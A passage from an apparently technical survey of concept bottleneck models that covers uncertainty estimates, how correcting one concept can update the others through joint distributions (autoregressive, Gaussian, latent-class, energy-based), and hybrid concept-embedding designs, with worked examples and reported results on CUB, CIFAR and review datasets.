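In the last two datasets, a split vote itself helps predict the label. The paper treats the resulting gain as a benefit of measuring uncertainty, but under the conditional measure of leakage the gain still counts as leakage, because the split is not part of the concept's true value. When a concept's average probability is near 0.5, the share of yes votes also reflects how far that average is from 0.5. If the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.55 produces a yes in about 69% of runs and an average of 0.60 in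 about 84%.

Dropout measures model uncertainty only if the designer summarises the repeated runs correctly. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) uses dropout to help choose which concepts to correct, scoring each concept by the entropy of its average probability. Ten runs that all give 0.5 get the same maximum score as ten runs split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, although only the runs in the second set disagree with each other. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs from this score would distinguish the two sets, giving 0 bits for the first and 0.53 bits for the second.

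### Counts of evidence

An evidential model needs only one run, because the network outputs the parameters of a Beta distribution directly. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, use this approach for skin disease. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, give the uncertainty formula for that model as

*u* = 2 / (α + β)

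The value of *u* is 1 for Beta(1,1) and 0.02 for both Beta(50,50) and Beta(90,10). The last two are equal because *u* measures only the amount of evidence, not whether it favours "present" or "absent".

Yes-or-no labels make the amount of evidence, α + β, hard to learn. One possible loss for a concept that is present is −log(α / (α + β)), which has the same value for Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50), so other parts of the training must determine α + β. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses Beta distributions to model clicks on ranked items, finds that in theory its distributions shrink to single points during training. In practice, early stopping and a penalty on narrow distributions prevent this. The paper cites the view that evidential uncertainty is a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of model uncertainty.

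*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the uncertainty *u* directly, towards 1 where the concept prediction is wrong and towards 0 where it is right. Because most concept predictions are right, it weights the two groups so that each counts equally. If 5% of predictions are wrong and this loss term alone determines *u*, a concept with a 5% chance of error gets a *u* of 0.5. A user can therefore rank concepts by *u*, but it is not the probability of an error.

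The most recent evidential models also account for dependence between concepts. In *Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models*, Qiu, Yue and colleagues (2026) keep each concept's uncertainty separate from its dependence on other concepts, so that changing either does not distort the other.

### A range of probabilities

A credal model reports a set of probabilities, usually an interval, without treating any value in it as more likely than another. The credal CBM of Mukherjee and colleagues, which classifies text, gets its intervals from five concept predictors that share one language model but differ in settings such as size and dropout rate. These differences matter because predictors trained alike would tend to make the same mistakes.

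The intervals also give bounds on the label's score. Suppose a restaurant review's score for "positive" is 2 × (good food) − (noisy), with intervals of 0.6 to 0.8 for good food and 0.1 to 0.5 for noisy. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the highest is 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If the score for "negative" cannot exceed 0.6, the disagreement about the concepts cannot change the label, and the user does not need to resolve it. These bounds may be wider than the range of scores the predictors actually produce, because the lowest value for good food and the highest value for noisy may come from different predictors.

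Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues train a separate output for data uncertainty on disagreement between annotators. They also train the model uncertainty estimate directly, using the size of the concept error as its target. The two estimates have separate weights and losses, so training one does not adjust the other. They caution that this separation alone does not make either estimate correct.

### What happens when part of the image is hidden?

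If a concept's spread reflects the evidence visible in an image, it should widen when someone hides the relevant part. Kim and colleagues tested this first on synthetic images of several handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. In their examples, covering the top half of a 7 sharply raised the uncertainty of both the concept "7" and the label.

One test on CUB covered a square in the middle of each photograph and counted how often uncertainty rose. It rose for a larger share of photographs in ProbCBM than in an ordinary CBM, a CBM with dropout or a concept embedding model. For the other three models, uncertainty was the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Larger patches and stronger colour changes produced larger increases in uncertainty. However, the square hides different parts of different birds, so this test does not show that uncertainty rose for the concepts that were covered.

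Individual photographs are better evidence of that. For the concept "buff-coloured legs", two photographs with the legs out of view had larger clouds, which lay between "present" and "absent". ProbCBM's uncertainty was also high for spots and horns in a photograph of a deer with neither visible, although the training labels gave every deer both features. The spread can thus help a user notice when the model has inferred a concept from the species.

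The warning is not dependable. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compared models on randomly chosen test images and found that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were visually unclear. The paper's model tended to give them higher uncertainty, calculated as *p*(1 − *p*) from a single probability. That formula gives 0.25 whenever the probability is 0.5, so it can flag an unclear concept but cannot identify the cause. The paper describes these examples as limited in scope.

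### Does a wide spread predict mistakes?

Kim and colleagues sorted the CUB test cases into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The groups with higher uncertainty had lower accuracy for both concepts and labels.

On restaurant reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.287 between disagreement among their five predictors and whether the final prediction was wrong. The correlation was 0.189 for an ordinary ensemble of five CBMs and 0.121 for a single CBM. Making the predictors' dropout rates equal lowered the correlation from 0.287 to 0.198. Even 0.287 is modest, so many wrong predictions come with narrow intervals.

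The estimate of data uncertainty had a correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the ordinary ensemble. Annotators used "unknown" most often for noise level. All annotators would give that answer for a review that never mentions noise, so this measure probably reflects missing information as well as disagreement.

Mukherjee and colleagues then divided the reviews at the median of each kind of uncertainty. The table shows label accuracy and the action they recommend.

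| | Low data uncertainty | High data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low model uncertainty | 78.8%: accept the prediction | 85.7%: send to a person |
| High model uncertainty | 56.6%: collect more training data | 65.3%: decline to predict |

The model was most accurate on reviews with low model uncertainty and high data uncertainty. For example, it correctly classified the one-word review "Disappointing." as negative, although the review does not mention the food or the service. A single uncertainty score could not separate such reviews from the clear ones that the model gets wrong.

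### Which concept should a user check first?

Uncertainty estimates can help a user who can check only a few of CUB's 112 concepts decide where to start. Kim and colleagues corrected groups of related concepts in order of the highest uncertainty in each group, and label accuracy rose faster than with a random order. But random order is a weak baseline. A user of an ordinary CBM can start with the concepts whose probabilities are closest to 0.5, and the experiment did not compare uncertainty ordering with that strategy.

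An uncertain concept is worth checking only if it affects the label. Suppose one concept has a probability *p* of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 in a species' score, and another has a *p* of 0.8 and a weight of 3. Each concept adds variance to the score equal to its weight squared times *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0025 for the first and 1.44 for the second. The user should check the second, even though the first is more uncertain.

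Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the five most uncertain concepts with their annotated values, and accuracy rose much more when they chose those concepts by data uncertainty than by model uncertainty. The gains were 19.1 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively, on film reviews, and 18.7 and 6.4 points on restaurant reviews. They suggest that annotators disagree most about the concepts that matter to the label, while model uncertainty often comes from rare cases that hardly affect the label.

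There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. The restaurant dataset has only four concepts, so by the time five corrections are allowed, the order of correction should make no difference. The film reviews had no record of annotator disagreement from which to learn data uncertainty. The comparison also includes no result for correcting concepts in a random order.

Correcting a concept also assumes that someone knows the right answer. If a bird's tail is out of view, a user looking at the same photograph cannot supply its colour. A person can help most easily when the image is clear but the model has had too few examples, which is when model uncertainty is high and data uncertainty is low. Ambiguous concepts are worth asking about if the user has another source, such as a second photograph or a physical examination.

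A user who doesn't know a concept's true value can sometimes still help by marking the concept as unreliable. Sui and colleagues' model then estimates it from related concepts that the model treats as reliable. Sui and colleagues tested this by reversing half of the concept predictions and marking a growing share of the reversed ones as unreliable, without correcting them. Concept and label accuracy improved on blood-cell images, CUB and synthetic data.

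In a related test on the blood cells, the experimenters reversed half of the concept predictions and assigned the maximum uncertainty to each reversed one. Label accuracy was 76.0% when the model used the uncertainties to control which concepts influenced others and 14.7% when it ignored them. The experimenters knew which predictions they had reversed, so these results are for uncertainty assigned to the right concepts.

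### Confident and wrong

Users miss errors when the spread is too narrow and waste time checking correct concepts when it is too wide. To choose what to check first, they only need riskier concepts to rank higher. Deferring every case whose spread exceeds a fixed threshold also requires that threshold to correspond to a known error rate, which the designer has to measure on labelled cases.

Attaching confidence to the wrong concepts can also worsen a label predictor's results. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh, 2026) tested language models on identifying scenes from lists of attributes, with or without a score for how well each attribute matched the image. With ten attributes, the scores raised one model's macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) from 0.61 to 0.87. When the scores were attached to the wrong attributes, results were 14 to 20 points worse than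 with the correct scores. The test used only 80 images of four kinds of scene.

A model can also learn confident errors from its labels. Li and colleagues studied erythema, a reddening of the skin that is harder to see on dark skin. For the same disease, annotators had marked erythema far less often on dark skin than on light skin (odds ratio 0.17). An evidential model trained on those labels reproduced the pattern on new images (odds ratio 0.25).

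They then tested whether the model's uncertainty could identify signs that the annotators had missed. Of 643 images labelled as having no erythema, 188 had dermatologist-checked captions that mentioned it. The uncertainty score separated these from the rest with an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. A baseline using only the rate at which annotators marked erythema for each disease reached 0.72.

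Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat faint redness as "absent". After many examples with the same omission, it would have plenty of evidence for the wrong answer, and *u* would be low. The captions are an imperfect check, because the dermatologists worked from the same photographs and may have mentioned redness because they expected it with the disease. Still, a clinician who used *u* to decide which concepts to check would have been no more likely to find these cases than one who picked images at random.

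## How can correcting one concept update the others?

When a user tells a model that a warbler is mainly yellow, she also gives it evidence about the color of the crown and belly, because mostly yellow birds tend to be yellow there too. A CBM that predicts each concept separately cannot use that evidence, so her correction leaves the other 111 concepts in CUB unchanged.

In the earlier example, a wing is either red or brown, and each colour has a probability of 0.5. If the user sets "red" to 1, "brown" stays at 0.5, so the share of samples with both colours, which no real wing has, rises from a quarter to a half. The user must then also set "brown" to 0, even though the first correction already implied it.

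A model that predicts each concept separately also often gets at least one wrong for a given image. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) report in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* that an ordinary CBM predicted 96.4% of CUB's concept values correctly but got all 112 right in only 36.4% of photographs.

A joint model instead learns one distribution over combinations of concepts. After a correction, it keeps only the combinations that agree with the user and rescales their probabilities:

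*p*(*c*<sub>R</sub> | *x*, *c*<sub>S</sub>) = *p*(*c*<sub>R</sub>, *c*<sub>S</sub> | *x*) / *p*(*c*<sub>S</sub> | *x*)

Here S is the set of corrected concepts and R is the rest. If the concepts are independent given the image, the right-hand side reduces to *p*(*c*<sub>R</sub> | *x*) and the correction has no effect on R. No model can list all the combinations of 112 concepts, so each method must describe the distribution compactly, and how it does so determines how accurately it can update R.

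A designer who knows how the concepts are related can specify the links by hand. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* passes corrections along a graph of these relations by reconstructing the activations in the layer just before the concepts. This reconstruction does not work for hard concepts, because rounding cannot be reversed. The other methods learn the links from data.

### Predicting concepts in a fixed order

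The autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts one after another. A small network for each concept receives the image features and the values of all earlier concepts:

*p*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c*<sub>1</sub> | *x*) × *p*(*c*<sub>2</sub> | *x*, *c*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *p*(*c*<sub>K</sub> | *x*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>K−1</sub>)

Suppose "red" comes first, with a probability of 0.5, and "brown" comes second, with a probability of 0.01 if the wing is red and 0.99 if it is not. Correcting "red" to 1 is easy, since the model then predicts "brown" with a probability of 0.01. Correcting "brown" is harder, because the model draws a value for "red" before it reaches "brown". Havasi and colleagues handle this with importance weights:

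1. The model goes through the concepts in order. It fixes each corrected concept at the user's value and draws every other concept at random, given the values so far.
2. Each sample gets a weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the model would have given to the user's values at their turn.
3. The model averages the label predictions of all samples using these weights, and divides by the sum of the weights.

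If the user sets "brown" to 1, the half of the samples with a red wing each get a weight of 0.01, and the half without one each get a weight of 0.99. The weighted probability of "red" is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.495) = 0.01, so correcting "brown" also updates "red", an earlier concept. The estimate becomes noisy when a correction contradicts most of the samples. Havasi and colleagues draw 200 samples, so if only one in a hundred fits the correction, about two samples carry nearly all the weight.

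On CUB, the autoregressive model got all the concepts right for 81.4% of photographs, compared with 68.0% for a hard CBM that predicts each concept separately. Label accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%. The autoregressive model gets all the concepts right about as often as it gets the species right, as expected when every species has one fixed set of concept labels. On the hospital records, where the concepts are bands of vital signs, the gains were smaller, from 38.7% to 41.0% for all concepts and from 46.6% to 48.5% for the label. The autoregressive model had the highest accuracy under correction on both datasets.

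Working through the concepts in sequence is slower. One pass through the hospital training data took 173 seconds instead of 27, and one pass through the bird data took 83 seconds instead of 51. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as a hard CBM to evaluate the CUB test set.

### One Gaussian over all the logits

The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues draws all the concepts at once. For each image, a network outputs a mean logit for every concept, μ(*x*), and a covariance matrix, Σ(*x*), which records how much each logit varies and which logits vary together. The model draws a set of logits, η, from this multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, applies the sigmoid to each, and draws a yes or no for each concept from the resulting probabilities. The likelihood of a combination is

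*p*(*c* | *x*) = ∫ [Π<sub>j</sub> *p*(*c*<sub>j</sub> | η<sub>j</sub>)] N(η; μ(*x*), Σ(*x*)) dη

The concepts are independent once the logits are known, so all the dependence between them comes from Σ. The integral has no exact solution, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate it by averaging over 100 random draws. They train the concept and label predictors jointly, using a Gumbel-Softmax estimate of the gradient. In the version that predicts Σ for each image, they penalize the off-diagonal entries of Σ<sup>−1</sup> to discourage the model from linking concepts that are related only through other concepts.

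To make a correction, the model replaces the logits of the corrected concepts with new values, η′<sub>S</sub>, and applies the standard formulas for a Gaussian with some of its variables known:

new mean = μ<sub>R</sub> + Σ<sub>RS</sub> Σ<sub>SS</sub><sup>−1</sup> (η′<sub>S</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>)

new covariance = Σ<sub>RR</sub> − Σ<sub>RS</sub> Σ<sub>SS</sub><sup>−1</sup> Σ<sub>SR</sub>

With one corrected concept and one other, the mean of the other moves by the covariance divided by the corrected concept's variance, times the size of the correction. Suppose "yellow primary colour" has a mean logit of −0.5 and "yellow crown" has −0.2, both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The user marks the primary colour as yellow, and the model moves its logit to 1.5:

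| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "yellow primary colour" | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean logit of "yellow crown" | −0.2 | −0.2 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.4 |
| Probability of "yellow crown" at that mean | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the crown's logit | 1 | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 |

One correction changed two concepts from "no" to "yes". The model samples from the whole distribution, so the average probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.46 to 0.79, slightly less than it would if the model used only the mean.

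Two concepts can occur together across a whole dataset and still have no covariance in Σ(*x*). The means depend on the image, so they may rise and fall together from one bird to the next, while Σ(*x*) describes only the uncertainty that remains for one image. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian to unnamed learned variables and points out that corrections barely change those variables if this remaining covariance is small. For the same reason, correcting one named concept barely changes another if their covariance in Σ(*x*) is small.

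A Gaussian also represents only linear relationships between pairs of logits. It can make two colours mutually exclusive by giving their logits a correlation of −1, but three logits cannot all have a correlation of −1 with one another. If red, brown and black are equally likely, some samples will therefore have two of these colours or none.

### Which logit should a correction use?

The user marks a concept as "present", and the formulas require a number for it. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule supplies one, but it can shift related concepts in the wrong direction. Suppose the model gives "yellow primary colour" a logit of 4, the 95th percentile in training is 3, and the user confirms that the bird is yellow. The rule lowers the logit from 4 to 3. With the variance and covariance from the example, this lowers the logit for "yellow crown" by 0.8, so the predicted probability of a yellow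 crown falls even though the user confirmed that the bird is yellow.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore set two requirements. A correction should make the user's answer more probable than before, and it should not move the logit so far that the model's own predictions for the other concepts no longer count. Their rule chooses the logits that make the user's answers most probable, subject to

(η′<sub>S</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sub>SS</sub><sup>−1</sup> (η′<sub>S</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>) ≤ χ²<sub>d, 0.99</sub>

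where *d* is the number of corrected concepts, and every logit must move in the direction of the user's answer. The inequality defines a 99% confidence region around the predicted means. For a single concept, the limit is 6.63, which allows a move of 2.58 standard deviations. In the example, the rule would raise the first logit from −0.5 to 2.08 instead of 1.5, and the average probability of a yellow crown would rise to 0.85.

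Park objects that this update conditions on a chosen logit, not on what the user said. Learning that a concept is present does not determine its logit, since under the model even a concept with a logit of 0 is present half the time. An exact update would average over every logit that could have produced a "yes", weighting each by its probability. In the example, this raises the probability of a yellow crown only from 0.46 to 0.54. The confidence-region rule raises it far too much here, although a large update can still help when the corrected concept reliably indicates the others.

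### Adding the covariance to a finished model

In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) freeze an existing hard CBM, use its logits as the means, and train only a small module to predict the covariance. Training the module on CUB took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for a full stochastic CBM. The 740 seconds exclude the 7,204 it took to train the original CBM.

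Label accuracy, averaged over a full series of corrections, was 95.5% for the original CBM, 96.8% for the post-hoc version and 96.7% for the full stochastic model. The corrections started with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. The full model improved faster over the first few corrections, which matter most in practice.

Hoffmann and colleagues raised the average further, to 97.0%, by practising corrections during training. In each pass through the data, they corrected 20 random sets of concepts per image and trained the module on the results. Training then took 14,084 seconds, longer than building a stochastic CBM from scratch.

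Switching the module off restores the original CBM's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest this could matter in medicine, where a regulator may have approved the original model and retraining it would mean seeking approval again.

They also compared four ways to choose the edited logit: a probability very close to 0 or 1, a probability of 0.05 or 0.95, Koh and colleagues' percentiles, and the confidence region. No method was best in every case. For a stochastic CBM with one covariance matrix for all images, average label accuracy was 96.7% with probabilities very close to 0 or 1 and 96.3% with the confidence region. With a separate matrix for each image, the figures were 96.5% and 96.6%.

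The choice between near-certain probabilities and percentiles mattered much more for the module that had been trained on corrections. Its training used near-certain probabilities, and in this comparison it averaged 97.1% with them but only 90.4% with percentiles. A designer who trains a model to respond to corrections should use the same rule for setting concept values when people correct it.

### A mixture of profiles

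Park's latent class CBM replaces the Gaussian with a set of profiles, each a typical combination of concepts such as "black wings and a black body". It treats concepts as independent within a profile, but they are still related overall because it is uncertain which profile fits the image. In Park's example, people who wear earrings often wear a necklace too because both are typical of dressing up, not because one causes the other.

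With *K* profiles, the distribution is

*p*(*c* | *x*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub>(*x*) Π<sub>j</sub> *p*(*c*<sub>j</sub> | profile *k*, *x*)

where π<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the image belongs to profile *k*. The image also affects the concepts directly. The logit of each concept is a score computed from the image plus a fixed adjustment for the profile, so a clearly visible red wing raises "red wing" in every profile.

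A correction changes only the profile weights. The model multiplies each weight by the probability that the profile gave to the user's answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two profiles are equally likely, and one gives two concepts a probability of 0.75 each while the other gives them 0.25 each:

| | High profile | Low profile | Second concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.50 |
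| The first is present | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 |
| The first is absent | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 |

This update follows exactly from the rules of probability, with no logit to choose and no sampling. Evidence also accumulates, so if both concepts turn out to be present, the high profile's weight rises to 0.9, and the probability of a third concept with the same probabilities in each profile rises to 0.70. With enough profiles, a mixture can represent any joint distribution of yes-or-no concepts. Three profiles with one wing colour each are enough for the case that a Gaussian cannot handle.

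An exact update also lets the model account for user mistakes. If the user answers wrongly 20% of the time, then under the high profile she says "present" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 instead of 0.75. Her answer then raises the probability of the second concept to 0.575 instead of 0.625. Park tested this on CUB by reversing 20% of the answers at random. Average accuracy over the series of corrections was 93.7% when the latent class model accounted for errors and 82.3% when it treated every answer as correct. No other model exceeded 84.0%. Park gave the models the true error rate, which a designer would have to estimate in practice.

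### Rating whole combinations

Xu and colleagues' energy-based CBM learns to score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, rather than computing the concepts and then the label. This score is called the energy, and a lower energy means a better fit. One network scores the image with the label, another scores the image with each concept, and a third scores all the concepts with the label. The joint energy is the weighted sum of these energies, and a combination's probability is proportional to e<sup>−joint energy</sup>.

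To predict, the model starts with provisional probabilities for the concepts and the label, adjusts them step by step to lower the energy, and rounds the result. Before any correction, this search got every concept right in 71.3% of CUB photographs, compared with 36.4% for an ordinary CBM. After a user corrects some concepts, the model holds them fixed and searches again over the rest.

The model predicted the concepts more accurately than an ordinary CBM, however many concepts the experimenters corrected. Its label accuracy under correction was lower, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the ordinary model's strict bottleneck. In their model, the image also affects the label directly. During prediction, the network that connects the concepts to the label has a weight of only 0.01, against 1 for each of the other two networks, so a corrected concept has little influence on the label compared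 with the image.

### What can a user inspect?

A stochastic CBM can use one covariance matrix for all images. Once the matrix is rescaled to correlations, a user can read the row for "yellow primary colour" to see which other concepts a correction will move, and in which direction. The matrix for CUB has 6,216 distinct pairs of concepts, so in practice she would look up one row or a cluster of related concepts. This version assumes that the links between concepts are the same for every bird.

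With a separate matrix for each image, the links between concepts can differ between a warbler and a gull. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend this version by default because it responded better to corrections on photographs. The shared matrix was slightly better only on synthetic data they generated with fixed correlations. However, with separate matrices, the user has to read a new one for every photograph instead of a single matrix showing how the concepts relate across all of them.

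Profiles are easier to describe in words. One of Park's bird profiles groups phoebes, pewees, flycatchers and a kingbird with the bank swallow, all small, plain, brownish-grey birds. Another groups several gulls with the Laysan albatross, which shares their white body and dark back. A user can see which profiles the model assigns a high probability for a photograph and how a correction shifts the weights between them. However, any verbal description of a profile is an interpretation, and a model with 200 profiles is a lot to read.

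An energy-based CBM can estimate specific conditional probabilities, such as how likely a black crown is in a Kentucky warbler with a black bill. For pairs of concepts in one species, Xu and colleagues' estimates differed from the true frequencies by less than 0.01 on average. This is an easy test on CUB because all birds of a species share the same labels, so the true frequencies within a species are all 0 or 1. An autoregressive CBM offers no such summary of how concepts relate, because the links are spread across a separate network for each concept.

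### What do the updates cost?

The size of a covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. The network has to output 6,328 values per image for 112 concepts, and 398,278 for the 892 concepts of CIFAR-100. Park ran the measurements on one graphics card, with ten profiles in the latent class model. The last column gives the time to correct ten concepts in each of 512 images.

| Concepts | Model | Parameters in the concept layer | Time for one training step | Time for corrections |
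|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hard CBM | 26 thousand | 5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| 100 | Stochastic CBM | 1.3 million | 10 ms | 673 ms |
| 100 | Latent class CBM | 29 thousand | 11 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 900 | Hard CBM | 231 thousand | 6 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 900 | Stochastic CBM | 104 million | 68 ms | 1,189 ms |
| 900 | Latent class CBM | 243 thousand | 11 ms | 2.8 ms |

Corrections in the stochastic model are slow because it solves the confidence-region problem separately for every image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found their model as fast as a hard CBM, but they timed ordinary evaluation without corrections. Even the slower figures are only about one to two milliseconds per image, which a radiologist correcting one x-ray would not notice. The difference matters more in experiments that simulate many thousands of corrections. The latent class model also takes longer to train as the number of profiles grows,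 so training one with 200 profiles would take longer than these figures suggest.

### How much do corrections improve the label?

Park compared the models using the same image encoders and corrected the most uncertain concept first. The table shows label accuracy averaged over the series of corrections.

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
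| Stochastic, one matrix for all images | 97.6% | 82.5% | 47.6% |
| Stochastic, one matrix per image | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Energy-based | 86.3% | 75.3% | 33.3% |
| Latent class | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

The CUB averages understate the differences between the models, because all but the energy-based model are close to 100% accuracy for most of the 112 corrections. After five corrections, the latent class model classified 96.9% of photographs correctly, the stochastic model 87.5% and the hard CBM 76.8%. The energy-based model's average on CIFAR-100 is below its accuracy before any correction, 37.6%, so the corrections lowered its accuracy on average.

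Part of the latent class model's lead comes from its training rather than its update rule. Park added a loss that also trains the label predictor on true concepts, which prepares it for corrected values. The other models in the table did not have this loss. When Park added it to the stochastic model on CIFAR-10, the gap between the two models shrank from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5. When neither model had the loss, the stochastic model was slightly ahead, at 83.0% against 82.7%.

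The CUB result also depends heavily on how the dataset labels its birds. Park's bird model has 200 profiles for 200 species, and training starts from profiles formed by grouping images with similar concept labels. Since all birds of a species have identical labels, these groups can come close to the species themselves, although the trained model still groups some similar-looking species together. A few corrections can then single out one profile and fill in most of the 112 concept values. If each photograph were labelled individually, labels would vary within a species, and each correction would probably reveal less about the other concepts.

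The order in which a user corrects concepts matters as much as the choice of model. In a separate comparison on CUB, the stochastic model reached 87.9% accuracy after five corrections when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, but only 76.1% when the order was random. A joint model can also estimate which concept's correction would most reduce uncertainty about the label. Choosing concepts this way raised the stochastic model's accuracy after five corrections from 71.4% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 87.9% to 84.4% on CUB.

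### When does the update mislead?

Learned links describe typical cases, so they can introduce errors in unusual ones. A male Wilson's warbler is yellow with a black cap. If the user correctly marks its primary colour as yellow, the Gaussian update from the example raises "yellow crown" from 0.45 to 0.80. This changes a narrowly correct prediction about the crown into a wrong one. A CBM with separate predictions would not change its score for the crown.

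She can repair this by correcting the crown as well, but only if she notices. An interface should therefore show which values a correction changed and let her confirm those that are already right. In a joint model, confirming a concept adds it to the set S, which prevents later corrections from changing it.

Early corrections can do harm, as several experiments have shown. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Park found that the stochastic model's label accuracy fell after the first few corrections and then recovered. Park attributes this to the model starting with the most uncertain concepts and moving their logits a long way, which shifts other logits in the wrong direction. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, Marcou and colleagues saw a similar dip in how well the remaining concepts were ranked, both for a stochastic CBM and for their extension of it. They used percentiles to set the edited logit,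 so the confidence-region rule cannot be the only cause.

A model trained on few concept labels may learn the links between concepts badly, and exact updating does not help if the learned distribution is wrong. Park kept only 3% of the concept labels for CIFAR-10 and corrected the concepts in random order. The latent class model's accuracy fell from 88.3% after ten corrections to 87.5% after fifty, while the accuracy of a hard CBM with no links between concepts rose from 87.7% to 88.5%.

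Links can also go out of date. Suppose a hospital trains a model during an outbreak in which fever and low blood pressure usually occur together. After the outbreak, the two signs may be unrelated, but correcting one will still change the model's probability for the other. In the mixture example, that probability would rise to 0.625 when it should have stayed at 0.50. Vandenhirtz and colleagues, Park, and Hoffmann and colleagues all tested corrections on data from the same source as the training data, so their results do not measure how much accuracy would fall if the links went out of date.

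A hospital could check for this by measuring how often recent patients with the first sign also have the second, and comparing that rate with the model's updated probability. Hoffmann and colleagues' design would make a repair relatively easy, since the hospital could retrain the covariance module on recent labelled cases without changing the concept predictor or the label predictor.

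## How do hybrid representations work?

A hybrid keeps a readable score for each named concept and adds a way for other information in the image to reach the label predictor. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a soft CBM can encode the difference between the animals only in the scores for "fur" and "tail", so a user who corrects a score erases that information. A hybrid stores the difference elsewhere. Designers have put it inside each concept, beside the concepts, or at the ends of a decision tree built on yes-or-no concepts, and the location determines what a correction erases.

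### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra information inside the concept. Their concept embedding model (CEM) works as follows:

1. An image network turns the image into a list of features.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn the features into two vectors, **c**⁺ for "present" and **c**⁻ for "absent".
3. A scoring function, shared by all concepts, computes from the two vectors the probability *p* that the concept is present. This is the number the user sees.
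4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: **ĉ** = *p* **c**⁺ + (1 − *p*) **c**⁻
5. The label predictor, a linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

Both vectors change from image to image, whereas ProbCBM compares every image with the same fixed pair. Suppose the "absent" vector for "fur" is (−1, 0) for every animal, while the "present" vector is (1, 0.5) for cats and (1, −0.5) for dogs:

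| | Score shown for "fur" | Vector passed on | Vector after the user sets "fur" to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | (0.80, 0.45) | (1, 0.5) |
| Dog | 0.90 | (0.80, −0.45) | (1, −0.5) |

The first number encodes the fur, and the second distinguishes cats from dogs. The user sees 0.90 for both animals, so she can't tell from the screen why the model classifies one as a cat. Her correction overwrites the mixing weight but doesn't change either vector, so the model can still distinguish the animals. In a soft CBM, the same correction made the model classify every dog as a cat.

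When a user makes a larger correction, such as raising a concept's probability from 0.1 to 1, the label predictor receives **c**⁺ instead of 0.1 **c**⁺ + 0.9 **c**⁻. It would seldom receive such a vector in ordinary training, because the model rarely gives a high score to a concept it tends to miss. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues therefore use RandInt, a method that makes random interventions during training. Each concept in each training image has a 0.25 probability of having its vectors mixed using the true value instead of *p*, which corrects about 28 of the 112 concepts per image. For those concepts, the label loss adjusts only the vector for the true state, so an image of a bird with a red wing changes the "present" vector for that concept and not the "absent" one.

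RandInt made CEMs respond much better to corrections, and the benefit levelled off at a probability of about 0.25. RandInt did not help the other kinds of CBM that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried it on.

On photographs of celebrities, with a very incomplete list of six concepts for 256 classes, the concept embedding model (CEM) was about five percentage points more accurate than a network of the same capacity trained without concepts. In CUB, photographs with the most similar vectors for "white wings" tended to show the same kind of bird, so the vector for a wing colour also holds information about the species.

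### A fixed pair to fall back on

Vectors computed from the image can go wrong when the image is unlike the training data. Suppose noise corrupts an x-ray, but a radiologist can still see the bone spur and marks it as present. In a CEM, her correction selects a "present" vector that the model computed from the noisy pixels. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning" in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). They found that a CEM's bottleneck still looked abnormal on noisy bird photographs after they corrected every concept. An ordinary CBM avoids the problem because a correction inserts the same constant for every image.

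Their alternative, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

**c**⁺ = **c̄**⁺ + (1 − H(*p*)) **r**⁺(*x*)

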